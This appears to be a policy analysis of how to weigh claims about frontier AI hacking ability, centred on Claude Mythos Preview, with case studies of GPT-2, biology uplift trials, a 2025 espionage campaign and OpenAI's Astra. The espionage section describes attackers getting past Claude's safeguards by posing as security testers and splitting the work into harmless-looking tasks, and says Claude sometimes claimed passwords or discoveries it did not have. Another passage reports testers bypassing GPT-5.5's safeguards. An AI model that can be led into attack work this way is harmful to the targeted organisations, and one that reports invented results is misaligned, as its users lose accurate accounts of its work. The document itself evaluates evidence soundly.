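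This result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If AI raised novices' success from 20% to 38% (invented rates, but the same 18-point gap), a trial would need about 100 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The RAND trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, and not all of them were novices. A task that nobody can finish can't show a difference between groups. The trial used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and other models from 2025, so it can't show how much Mythos Preview would help someone. Trials take months, and by the time researchers publish one, developers have usually released stronger models.

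Some researchers would drop the statistical test. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an attempted trial with volunteers and concludes that researchers should describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing whether uplift occurred. It argues that nobody currently uses such studies to make a single yes-or-no decision. That is no longer true for national-security claims, since companies and governments have both made decisions about whether to release a model. Those decisions need a number and a threshold. Descriptions are still valuable because they can explain where the help came from. In the RAND trial, for example, novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, which suggests that AI mainly helped them get started.

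### Judge the harm separately

Testing the model can't settle a consequence claim, because the consequences also depend on other factors, such as how quickly organizations patch their software. In an invented example, 1,000 utilities run the same flawed program, and its maker releases a patch today. Attackers need 30 days to turn the patch into an exploit without AI, and five days with a new model. The table shows how many utilities would still be unpatched when the exploit was ready in each case.

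| How fast utilities patch | Unpatched on day 5 (with the model) | Unpatched on day 30 (without it) |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the rest every 20 days | 841 | 354 |
| Half of the rest every 3 days | 315 | 1 |

The model has the same ability in both rows, but the number of exposed utilities on day 5 differs by more than 500.

Outsiders can study patching without access to the model. According to its public record of flaws, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to software maintainers by 2 November and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. These figures are evidence about how fast maintainers can work, but they don't include the further delay before users install the patches. Attackers' intentions are harder to measure, and the best evidence about them is often secret. A company that predicts a disaster should therefore list its assumptions about attackers, defenders and patching separately,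 so that an intelligence officer can challenge those about attackers and a utility engineer can challenge the rest.

### Have the results checked

Checking every reported flaw may take too long, but experts can check a random sample. In an invented example, a company reports that its new model found 1,000 flaws. Experts draw 100 of them at random and confirm that 80 are real. The obvious estimate is that 800 of the 1,000 are real, but a different sample might have contained 75 real flaws or 86. A standard way to allow for this is the Wilson interval:

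(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the confirmed share (0.8), n is the sample size (100) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula gives 0.711 and 0.867, so about 711 to 867 of the flaws are probably real. Suppose an older model had already found 500 of the real ones.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws among the 1,000 | 711 | 800 | 867 |
| Already found by the older model | 500 | 500 | 500 |
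| Added by the new model | 211 | 300 | 367 |

The company announced 1,000 flaws, and its new model probably contributed between 211 and 367. If a fuzzer could have found some of those, the model's contribution would be smaller.

The share of flaws confirmed in a sample can be applied to the rest only if the sample is random. By 2 November, Anthropic's record listed 37,966 possible flaws found by Claude models. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. It would be a mistake to multiply the total by that rate and conclude that almost 36,000 are real, because Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look serious, so the reviewed ones probably differ from the rest. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also says that the confirmed share includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers won't fix. The 94.2% is therefore good evidence that most of the reviewed reports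 described real flaws, but much weaker evidence of how many were new or useful.

Who does the checking also matters. The firms that Anthropic hired gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude for 88% of 1,868 flaws, but of the 302 flaws that Claude rated critical, they agreed on only 170. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply rules of their own that Claude can't see. Maintainers also know best how people use their software, so anyone writing a headline about "critical" flaws should say who rated them.

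### Publish what can safely be published

Much of the information outsiders need would be useless to an attacker. A company can publish how many attempts its model made, what they cost, how often it failed and how many of its reports were false alarms, without naming any flawed program. Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in April that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel" and left out the false-alarm rate. Anthropic has since published review figures that partly address their complaint.

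A company can withhold dangerous details and still commit to them by publishing a hash of the file that contains them, as Anthropic did in April. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Anthropic uses a public function called SHA-3-512 for its public record of flaws, so once it releases a report, anyone can compute the file's hash and compare it with the one published earlier. The file includes the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings.

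A match proves that Anthropic had the file, but not that its contents are true. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files "could be empty". A match also doesn't prove the date that Anthropic lists beside each hash, which comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. To establish a date independently, someone else needs to have saved a copy of the page.

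A dishonest company could also publish hashes of a thousand guesses and later reveal only the 50 that proved right. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash, so outsiders can count the guesses it never reveals. But when it withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers see only the hash and the date, and can't learn what was wrong.

Delayed disclosure eventually lets outsiders read the vulnerability report itself. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out a policy of telling the software's maintainers first and the public later. Outsiders can then reproduce the flaw, which proves that it is real, but not that the model found it without expert help or that it is typical of the thousands still secret. VulnCheck, the security firm that published Garrity's analysis, wrote that the real test of the policy would come when 168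 findings reached their 90-day deadline. A drawback of waiting is that somebody may patch a flaw before Anthropic reports it. Garrity found 18 such cases, in which the model's discovery made no practical difference.

Secrecy can also protect the test, as with Scale AI's DualChem questions. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* similarly relies in part on private hacking challenges, so a model that does well on them probably didn't memorise the answers. But outsiders can't judge whether the tasks were realistic or fairly marked. Using the tasks can also compromise their secrecy, because a tester who runs the model on the developer's computers has to send the tasks there.

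Some evidence, such as a comparison with the tools an intelligence agency already uses, is too sensitive even for delayed publication. The best option may then be a cleared reviewer, an independent expert whom the government allows to see the secret material. The reviewer could report whether the claim met the threshold without explaining how. The public would know that a qualified person had looked at the evidence, but would still have to trust that person's judgment and independence. The public would learn very little if the company or the government could choose a friendly reviewer or stop an unfriendly one from publishing their findings.

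## What did Anthropic claim for Claude Mythos Preview, and what did others find?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three examples. In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In the video library FFmpeg, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

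Some of these flaws would be more useful to an attacker than others. An attacker could use the OpenBSD flaw to knock a service offline, but not to take control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's tests, thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. Their most alarming public example was a 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, which could give an attacker anywhere on the internet complete control of a server. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the exploit without human help after the initial request.

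The search method was simple. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model, in effect, to find a security flaw. They ran many copies of the model at once, each on a different file, starting with the files it had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for exploits overnight and had working ones in the morning.

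Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. The 11 named partners included Apple and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it hadn't released commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

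The April statements fall into the four parts of a national-security claim as follows.

| What Anthropic claimed | Part | What it offered in support |
|---|---|---|
| The model found thousands of serious flaws | Capability | A few patched examples, hashes, and outside reviews of 198 reports |
| It can turn flaws into working attacks by itself | Capability | The FreeBSD exploit and several Linux exploits |
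| It is a leap beyond earlier models | Margin | Tests against Claude Opus 4.6 |
| It surpasses all but the most skilled humans | Margin | Experts' estimates that some of its exploits would have taken them weeks |
| Such skills will soon spread, and the harm could be severe | Consequence | A forecast based on the pace of AI progress |
| Chosen defenders should have the model first | Remedy | An argument that they need time to fix their software |

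In April, Anthropic's figure of "thousands" of flaws was partly an estimate. Its contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining reports were similar, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

### What the critics wanted to see

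Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out in the Observer that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing security tools. She also questioned how much human review went into the results, and complained in the Guardian that withholding the model stopped independent experts from evaluating the company's claims.

Her point about false positives was right. Agreement on severity among 198 reviewed reports doesn't show how many false alarms the model raised. Anthropic later released more figures. According to the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer, a fierce critic of the company, the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of these and judged 90.6%, or about 1,590, to be real. So roughly one in ten of the checked reports was a false alarm, even after the model had filtered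 its own findings. This is a good rate for a search tool, but people had checked only 28% of the reports that the model rated as serious.

The complaint about existing tools was only partly fair, because people had already run fuzzers on FFmpeg and many of the other programs for years. The model found nearly all the flaws by itself, but researchers worked with it to make some of its browser exploits more severe. One result was a web page that let an attacker write directly to the core of a visitor's operating system. This is evidence that the model could build such an attack with expert help, but not that it could do so alone.

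Bruce Schneier and David Lie were more sympathetic, writing on Schneier on Security that Anthropic seemed to be trying to act responsibly, but they objected to a private company deciding which infrastructure to defend first. They argued that models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers and the Linux kernel, and that the Glasswing partners make much of this software. Medical devices, industrial equipment and regional banks' systems resemble the training data less, but an attacker who already understands them could supply the knowledge the model lacks. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted companies to share overall performance figures, submit to independent audits, and fund access for academics and civil-society groups.

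The computer scientist Cal Newport urged people to discount what AI companies say about their own products. That advice is sensible when a company's word is the only evidence. It is less useful for the FreeBSD flaw, since anyone with the right skills can study the flaw and its patch without trusting Anthropic.

### Finding a flaw when you know where it is

The AISLE test mentioned earlier challenges the margin claim most directly, because smaller public models reproduced many of Anthropic's examples. According to *The National Academies Launders Mythos*, a hostile post on Ottenheimer's blog flyingpenguin, all eight open-weight models in one test detected the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

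AISLE's testers knew where to look, which can greatly affect the results. Suppose a program has 1,000 files and one contains a serious flaw. A cheap model always recognises the flaw when it sees the right file, but it also raises a false alarm on one in ten harmless files. It gets a perfect score if testers give it only the flawed file, but on the whole program it raises about 101 alarms, of which 100 are false. A better model, with a false alarm on one in 500 harmless files, would raise about three, of which two are false. Both models would pass a test on the flawed file alone, but a small team of volunteers could use only the better one on the whole program.

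AISLE's result shows that small models can recognise some of these flaws, but not that they would have found them in a search of the whole program. Schneier and Lie mention research in which similar models caught nearly every real flaw but also reported plausible-sounding ones in code that had already been fixed.

A defender of the small models could reply that Anthropic also added many supporting steps around its own model, including ranking the files and rechecking each report. The same steps might filter out many of a small model's false alarms. To settle the question, someone would have to give both models the same unfamiliar code and the same budget, and count the confirmed flaws.

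The closest thing to such a test may be Mythos Preview's scan of curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most heavily audited software in the world. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws at a more advanced level than earlier tools. This result is evidence against Mythos Preview being much better than those tools at finding flaws, though any model would find few after others had already removed most of them.

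### The larger gap is in writing exploits

Anthropic replied to its critics that the bigger change was in exploitation. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits was a "step-change over previous frontier models" and a main reason for the restricted release.

The company's own numbers support this. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. This test left out the sandbox that protects real users. In another test, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. They graded the worst crash from one to five, where five meant complete control of what the program did next. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched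 programs.

The same researchers also reported that Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but couldn't exploit any of them even after several thousand scans. All its successful Linux exploits started from an ordinary user account on the machine. On the FreeBSD flaw, Mythos Preview's advantage was that it didn't need human guidance. An outside company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw with guidance.

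Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the recent trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from two public exploit-writing tests, UK AISI's simulated networks, and one of Anthropic's own tests. The index therefore relies partly, but not entirely, on Anthropic's figures.

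Epoch AI also found a reason why many people believed GPT-5.5 had already caught up with Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved during development) that was weaker than the one Glasswing partners received. GPT-5.5 was very close to the early checkpoint but clearly behind the later one, so the gap had shrunk less by June than many reports suggested.

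### UK AISI's simulated attacks

UK AISI provided the strongest public evidence from outside Anthropic. In April, it reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

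In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported test results for a newer checkpoint. That checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", the range built around industrial equipment, where the earlier one had got stuck. This partly answers whether the model could cope with less familiar systems, although a simulation is much tidier than a real plant.

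| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | Plausible true rate | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | 3 of 10 |

The plausible rates are 95% Wilson intervals, calculated with the formula given earlier. For three successes in ten, p is 0.3 and n is 10, so the formula becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, which gives 0.108 and 0.603. For six in ten, it becomes (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, which gives 0.313 and 0.832.

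These ranges overlap so much that the results on "The Last Ones" can't show that the newer checkpoint is better than GPT-5.5. The two models had nine successes in 20 attempts between them. If those nine had been distributed at random among the attempts, one model or the other would have had at least six of them about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint's three successes on "Cooling Tower" and its scores on other tests strengthen the case for a real difference.

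An attacker may not care much about the exact success rate. Even if the earlier checkpoint's true rate was only 11%, ten independent attempts would give about a two-thirds chance of at least one success. But this assumes the attacker can keep trying, as a model can in UK AISI's undefended ranges. On a defended network, the first failed attempt might alert defenders, who could then lock the attacker out. This is partly why UK AISI wouldn't say whether the model could succeed there.

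The institute's shorter exercises were too easy to show the limits of Mythos Preview's abilities. In February, the institute had estimated that the length of task that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. But Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises every time, so the institute couldn't tell whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

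### What happened once defenders had the model

Ten days after the announcement, a reader commented on Schneier's blog that there had been no flood of patches for critical flaws, and so there was no evidence for Anthropic's claims. This was a fair test, and the number of serious flaws reported soon rose sharply. Epoch AI counted high and critical entries for 21 notable organisations in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

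The partners' accounts were mostly enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed more than 400 security bugs in April with the model's help, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing*. Mozilla considered the model as capable as the world's best security researchers, though Epoch AI adds that none of the flaws were of an entirely new kind. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff considered the false-positive rate better than human testers'. By June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the partners' total at more than 10,000 high or critical flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations to the programme.

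These reports are good evidence that the model finds real flaws, but weaker evidence that it finds many more than its predecessors would have, because the partners also started searching much harder. Epoch AI makes this point about its own CVE figures. If a company with $10,000 of free usage finds ten times as many flaws as it did with a $1,000 budget, the larger budget may explain the whole increase. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said it did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it was describing work with several frontier models, including OpenAI's.

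Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Its skill at writing exploits helps with this, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. This advantage could still matter a great deal to maintainers, who have to read every report.

In June, more than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives wrote to the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7. Many of the signatories had relevant experience because they used rival models in their work. They were also asking officials to lift the restrictions on Anthropic's models, and the case for doing so is stronger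 if other models are just as capable.

### How a senator's remark became a false story

On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing that the government should require tests of frontier models before release.

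The Economist quoted the remark on 14 June, and it spread across social media about a week later. Some users took it to mean that the model had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* describes posts that rephrased it as the NSA confirming a breach. Warner had been talking about a test, and the NSA had confirmed nothing. Mishra's (2026) summary for the news app Inshorts, *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours*, kept "almost all" in the text but dropped "almost" from the headline. The headline also attributed "our classified systems", which could belong to any part of the government, to the NSA.

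IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* did report that no government agency had confirmed the claim. The outlet soon published *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, after the Economist's Shashank Joshi explained on 21 June that he had quoted Warner accurately but should have added caveats.

Joshi warned against reading the remark literally. He thought the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions. That was his inference, but Tom's Hardware reported as fact that testers had paired the model with other tools, so the correction was being exaggerated too.

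An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account than the claim that the model had broken into almost every classified system. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together through Project Glasswing, and that it had found certain flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours. This didn't mean the model had exploited the flaws in that time, the official said. TechRadar combined the two accounts in its summary, reporting that the NSA had confirmed flaws in nearly all classified systems, although the NSA had declined to comment.

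The official's account suggests that the model is useful to people testing secure systems. The public doesn't know how many systems the test covered, what access the model had at the start, how serious the flaws were, or whether an ordinary scanner would have found them. Warner or Rudd may have exaggerated, or the official may have played down the result, and outsiders can't tell which without a published record of the test.

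### Which parts of the claim held up?

| Part of the claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: finds thousands of real flaws | Confirmed | By November, outside firms had confirmed about 6,000 reports from Claude models, including some duplicates |
| Capability: attacks weakly defended networks | Confirmed | UK AISI's simulated attacks |
| Capability: attacks well-defended networks | Unknown | No detailed public test |
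| Margin: better than earlier models at writing exploits | Confirmed | Anthropic's tests, and outside tests that agree with them |
| Margin: better than earlier models at finding flaws | Partly confirmed | Fewer false alarms, but no comparison on an equal budget |
| Consequence: severe harm if such skills spread | Unknown | Depends on attackers and on how fast people patch |
| Remedy: give chosen defenders a head start | Partly confirmed | Partners fixed many flaws, but most reported flaws still lacked a patch in November |

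The lack of a catastrophe after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it doesn't show that the forecast of harm had already failed, as some sceptics argued. GPT-5.5 was weaker at writing exploits than the version of Mythos Preview that partners used, and it had safeguards, though imperfect ones. The Decoder reports that UK AISI's testers took six hours to develop a way around them that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. There may also have been break-ins that nobody has discovered yet. And as long as Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, the lack of attacks with it couldn't count against the forecast, since withholding it was meant to prevent them.

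The case for the remedy also depends on who didn't get access. Two weeks after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA had access to the model but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks and power plants, didn't. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but CISA couldn't use a briefing to search those systems for flaws.

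## How have other claims of this kind held up?

### GPT-2: a model held back in 2019

In February 2019, seven years before Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, OpenAI declined to release a text-writing model called GPT-2. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). He and his co-authors feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts and spam. They also thought such models would make disinformation campaigns cheaper, which was their concern closest to national security.

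OpenAI supported the claim with test scores, a technical paper and samples of GPT-2's writing. It admitted in a footnote that it had hand-picked the samples. On familiar topics, the model produced something reasonable about half the time. This was fair evidence that GPT-2 could write a plausible page, but OpenAI offered no measurement of how much money the model would save a propagandist who could already hire writers. Outsiders could try only a small version, which MIT Technology Review said was 8% of the full model's size.

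OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same model. In May, it switched to a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and giving the largest to selected partners. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of OpenAI's August progress report, mentions that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released. It published the full model in November.

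The lack of known misuse is only weak evidence that GPT-2 was a false alarm. OpenAI's partners had found that the model's text could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very difficult to detect, so a propagandist who used it might have left few signs. The public also had only the weaker versions for most of those nine months. The five copies are stronger evidence, but they count against the decision to withhold the model. If five groups could build it within six months, withholding it could delay a determined propagandist only briefly.

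*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral board choose who gets early access, because testers chosen by a developer may fear losing their access if they report something unflattering. Anthropic chose its own Glasswing partners in 2026. A staged release also depends on keeping secret whatever is reserved for later stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later.

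### Biological weapons: who gets the help?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI later wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that in June 2025, as its models approached that level, it had described the extra safeguards it was preparing. In July 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as High.

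OpenAI said this was a precaution, and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice that much help. The rating was therefore more a decision about safeguards than a finding about the model, which makes it hard to prove wrong. Outsiders could try to get past the product's safeguards, but they couldn't test the model without them.

In June 2026, Anthropic made a stronger claim about a different group of users. It wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because a model might save a trained team months of work on a known weapon without helping it invent a new one. But outsiders would need secret or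 dangerous information to check either statement fully.

The best public evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Some had AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. Earlier hands-on studies were short or involved ten people or fewer. Hong's team registered their methods in advance and had independent judges assess the results, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

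Only four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have nearly erased the difference.

So few participants succeeded that the trial can't measure the effect of AI precisely. A standard 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to about 7 points higher. The results are therefore consistent with AI doubling the novices' success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The researchers would have needed roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

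The trial counts against the strong claim that a chatbot from mid-2025 could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. Even with AI, about 95% of them didn't finish. The trial is much weaker evidence about the claims OpenAI and Anthropic actually made. OpenAI's framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Hong's internet group had the internet of 2025. A model could therefore reach High by OpenAI's standard and still add little to what Hong's novices could find online. Newer models may also give novices better advice, which a trial of older ones can't measure.

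Experts are likely to get stuck in different places than novices. A novice may contaminate a sample, and written advice may not prevent that. A trained biologist rarely makes that mistake but might spend weeks working out why an experiment failed, and a model could shorten that time. Hong's trial had no experts, so it couldn't detect this kind of help, and its result neither supports nor refutes Anthropic's statement about well-resourced groups. Testing that statement would take a trial with experts and a 2026 model, and the people running it might have to keep the results secret.

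### The spying campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic claimed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. It estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, and believed this was the first documented large cyberattack that ran mostly without people.

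The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in. Claude sometimes made the attackers' work harder by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, or by presenting public information as a secret discovery.

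The figure of 80% to 90% depends on what you count. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person worked for two to ten minutes, so Claude did at least 86% of that stage by time. But this leaves out building the software that ran the campaign. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had built this software and that it was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

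Anthropic's first account also overstated the speed of the attack. A day after publishing its web post about the campaign, the company changed "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Speed was one of its main reasons for thinking that Claude was working alone. Several requests per second is still too fast for a person, so the correction didn't overturn that conclusion, but outsiders couldn't have found the error themselves.

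Many security researchers were more troubled by what Anthropic left out. Companies that report a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the tools they used. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that other organisations can search their own records for these traces to see whether the same attackers hit them. Anthropic published no indicators, and it expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the group without giving its reasons.

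The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's report gave defenders nothing to act on, and that the attackers' techniques were ordinary and detectable with existing tools. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up. Others questioned Anthropic's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling the report "a marketing stunt". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Anthropic's competitor Meta, told a senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are meant to control.

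Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others it had agreements with. This may have protected some possible victims, but nobody else could check. He also gave some reasons for blaming China. The group's computers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he had other evidence that he couldn't disclose.

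### Evidence about an attacker

Investigators can't rerun a spying campaign to check a disputed finding, as testers can with a model. The campaign took place on the victims' computers, and the people responsible were trying to hide. Investigators have to show that the break-ins happened, that one group was behind them, and that the group worked for a particular government. Claude's skill at hacking is relevant to the break-ins, but it is not evidence of who employed the hackers.

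Anthropic could see the attackers' accounts and everything they asked Claude to do, which is excellent evidence that somebody misused its product. It could see less of what happened inside the victims' networks, and it could not directly observe the people giving the orders. Some clues to the attackers' identity are ambiguous or can be faked. Office hours in Beijing are also office hours in Singapore and Manila, and a careful attacker could take another country's holidays off to mislead investigators. Overlap with known Chinese computers is better evidence, but outsiders can judge it only if they know which computers are involved.

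Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it strange for Chinese state hackers to use an American company's model, since the company was likely to notice them and they could have used a private model instead. She suggested that they might have wanted attention. Her theory is speculative, but it is hard to weigh against Anthropic's without seeing the undisclosed evidence.

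SC Media listed evidence that could strengthen a claim like this, including indicators that researchers could analyse, statements from victims, support from government agencies, and checks by outside experts. The first disclosure had none of these, so the public had to trust Anthropic about the Chinese state's role, which caused much of the alarm. Anthropic may still have been right, and it may have had good reasons to protect victims or sources.

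At a congressional hearing in December 2025, recorded in House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the investor and former security chief Michael Coates cited the claim as a real-world example. He conceded that the techniques may not have been new, but thought using AI to coordinate them was a meaningful change. His argument holds whether the hackers were Chinese spies or criminals. Some retellings exaggerated Anthropic's claim. CyberScoop wrote that Anthropic claimed the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had claimed about 30 targets and a handful of breaches.

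Anthropic has since published at least one attribution that readers can compare with public reporting, which they couldn't do with GTG-1002. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator who attacked Ukrainian and European targets, and notes that the attribution fits public reporting about Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

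On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's framework. The company cited internal tests and expert assessments but gave no scores. Being unable to rule out a capability is weak evidence by itself, for the reason given earlier, but OpenAI did act on it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

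On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model meets the Critical threshold, making it the company's first at that level. This claim could be wrong. A model meets the threshold if it can find zero-days of every severity level and write working exploits for them in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

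The evidence had also improved. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days that weren't part of the test.

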